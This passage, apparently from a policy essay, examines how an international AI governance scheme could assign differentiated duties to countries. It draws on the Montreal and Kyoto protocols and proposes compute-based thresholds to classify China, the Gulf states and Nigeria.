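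The proposal fits what India, Brazil and Nigeria say they want, and it would put most of the burden where most of the danger is. It also includes incentives similar to the ozone fund, such as AI development funds, long-term training and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Regular public assessments, which would affect countries' reputations, are meant to discourage them from leaving, but Canada's departure from Kyoto suggests that reputation alone is a weak deterrent.

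The World Internet Conference complicates this argument by also warning of a "barrel effect". Just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, a regulatory gap in any one country could become a risk for the whole world. If that is true of the most dangerous models, countries can safely have different duties for reporting and testing, but not different prohibitions. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by giving every country the same final goal. The conference's table of lessons from other fields covers nuclear safety, climate, trade, health and transport, but omits the ozone treaty.

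China's place in such a scheme would be disputed. It still counts as a developing country in the climate talks, though it produces nearly a third of the world's emissions. It belongs with Brazil by income per person but with the United States by technology, and the proposal includes both criteria without a rule for which should prevail when they conflict. The Gulf monarchies would also be hard to classify, because they are rich but receive developing-country terms under both the climate and ozone treaties.

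Negotiators could avoid much of this argument by defining the groups with a numerical threshold, as the Montreal Protocol did with its 0.3 kilograms per person, and recalculating each country's figure every year. For AI, the figure could be the computing power on a country's territory or the size of the largest model its developers have trained. On either measure, China would have full duties from the start, the Emirates would probably acquire them within a few years, and Nigeria would keep lighter duties until it reached the threshold.
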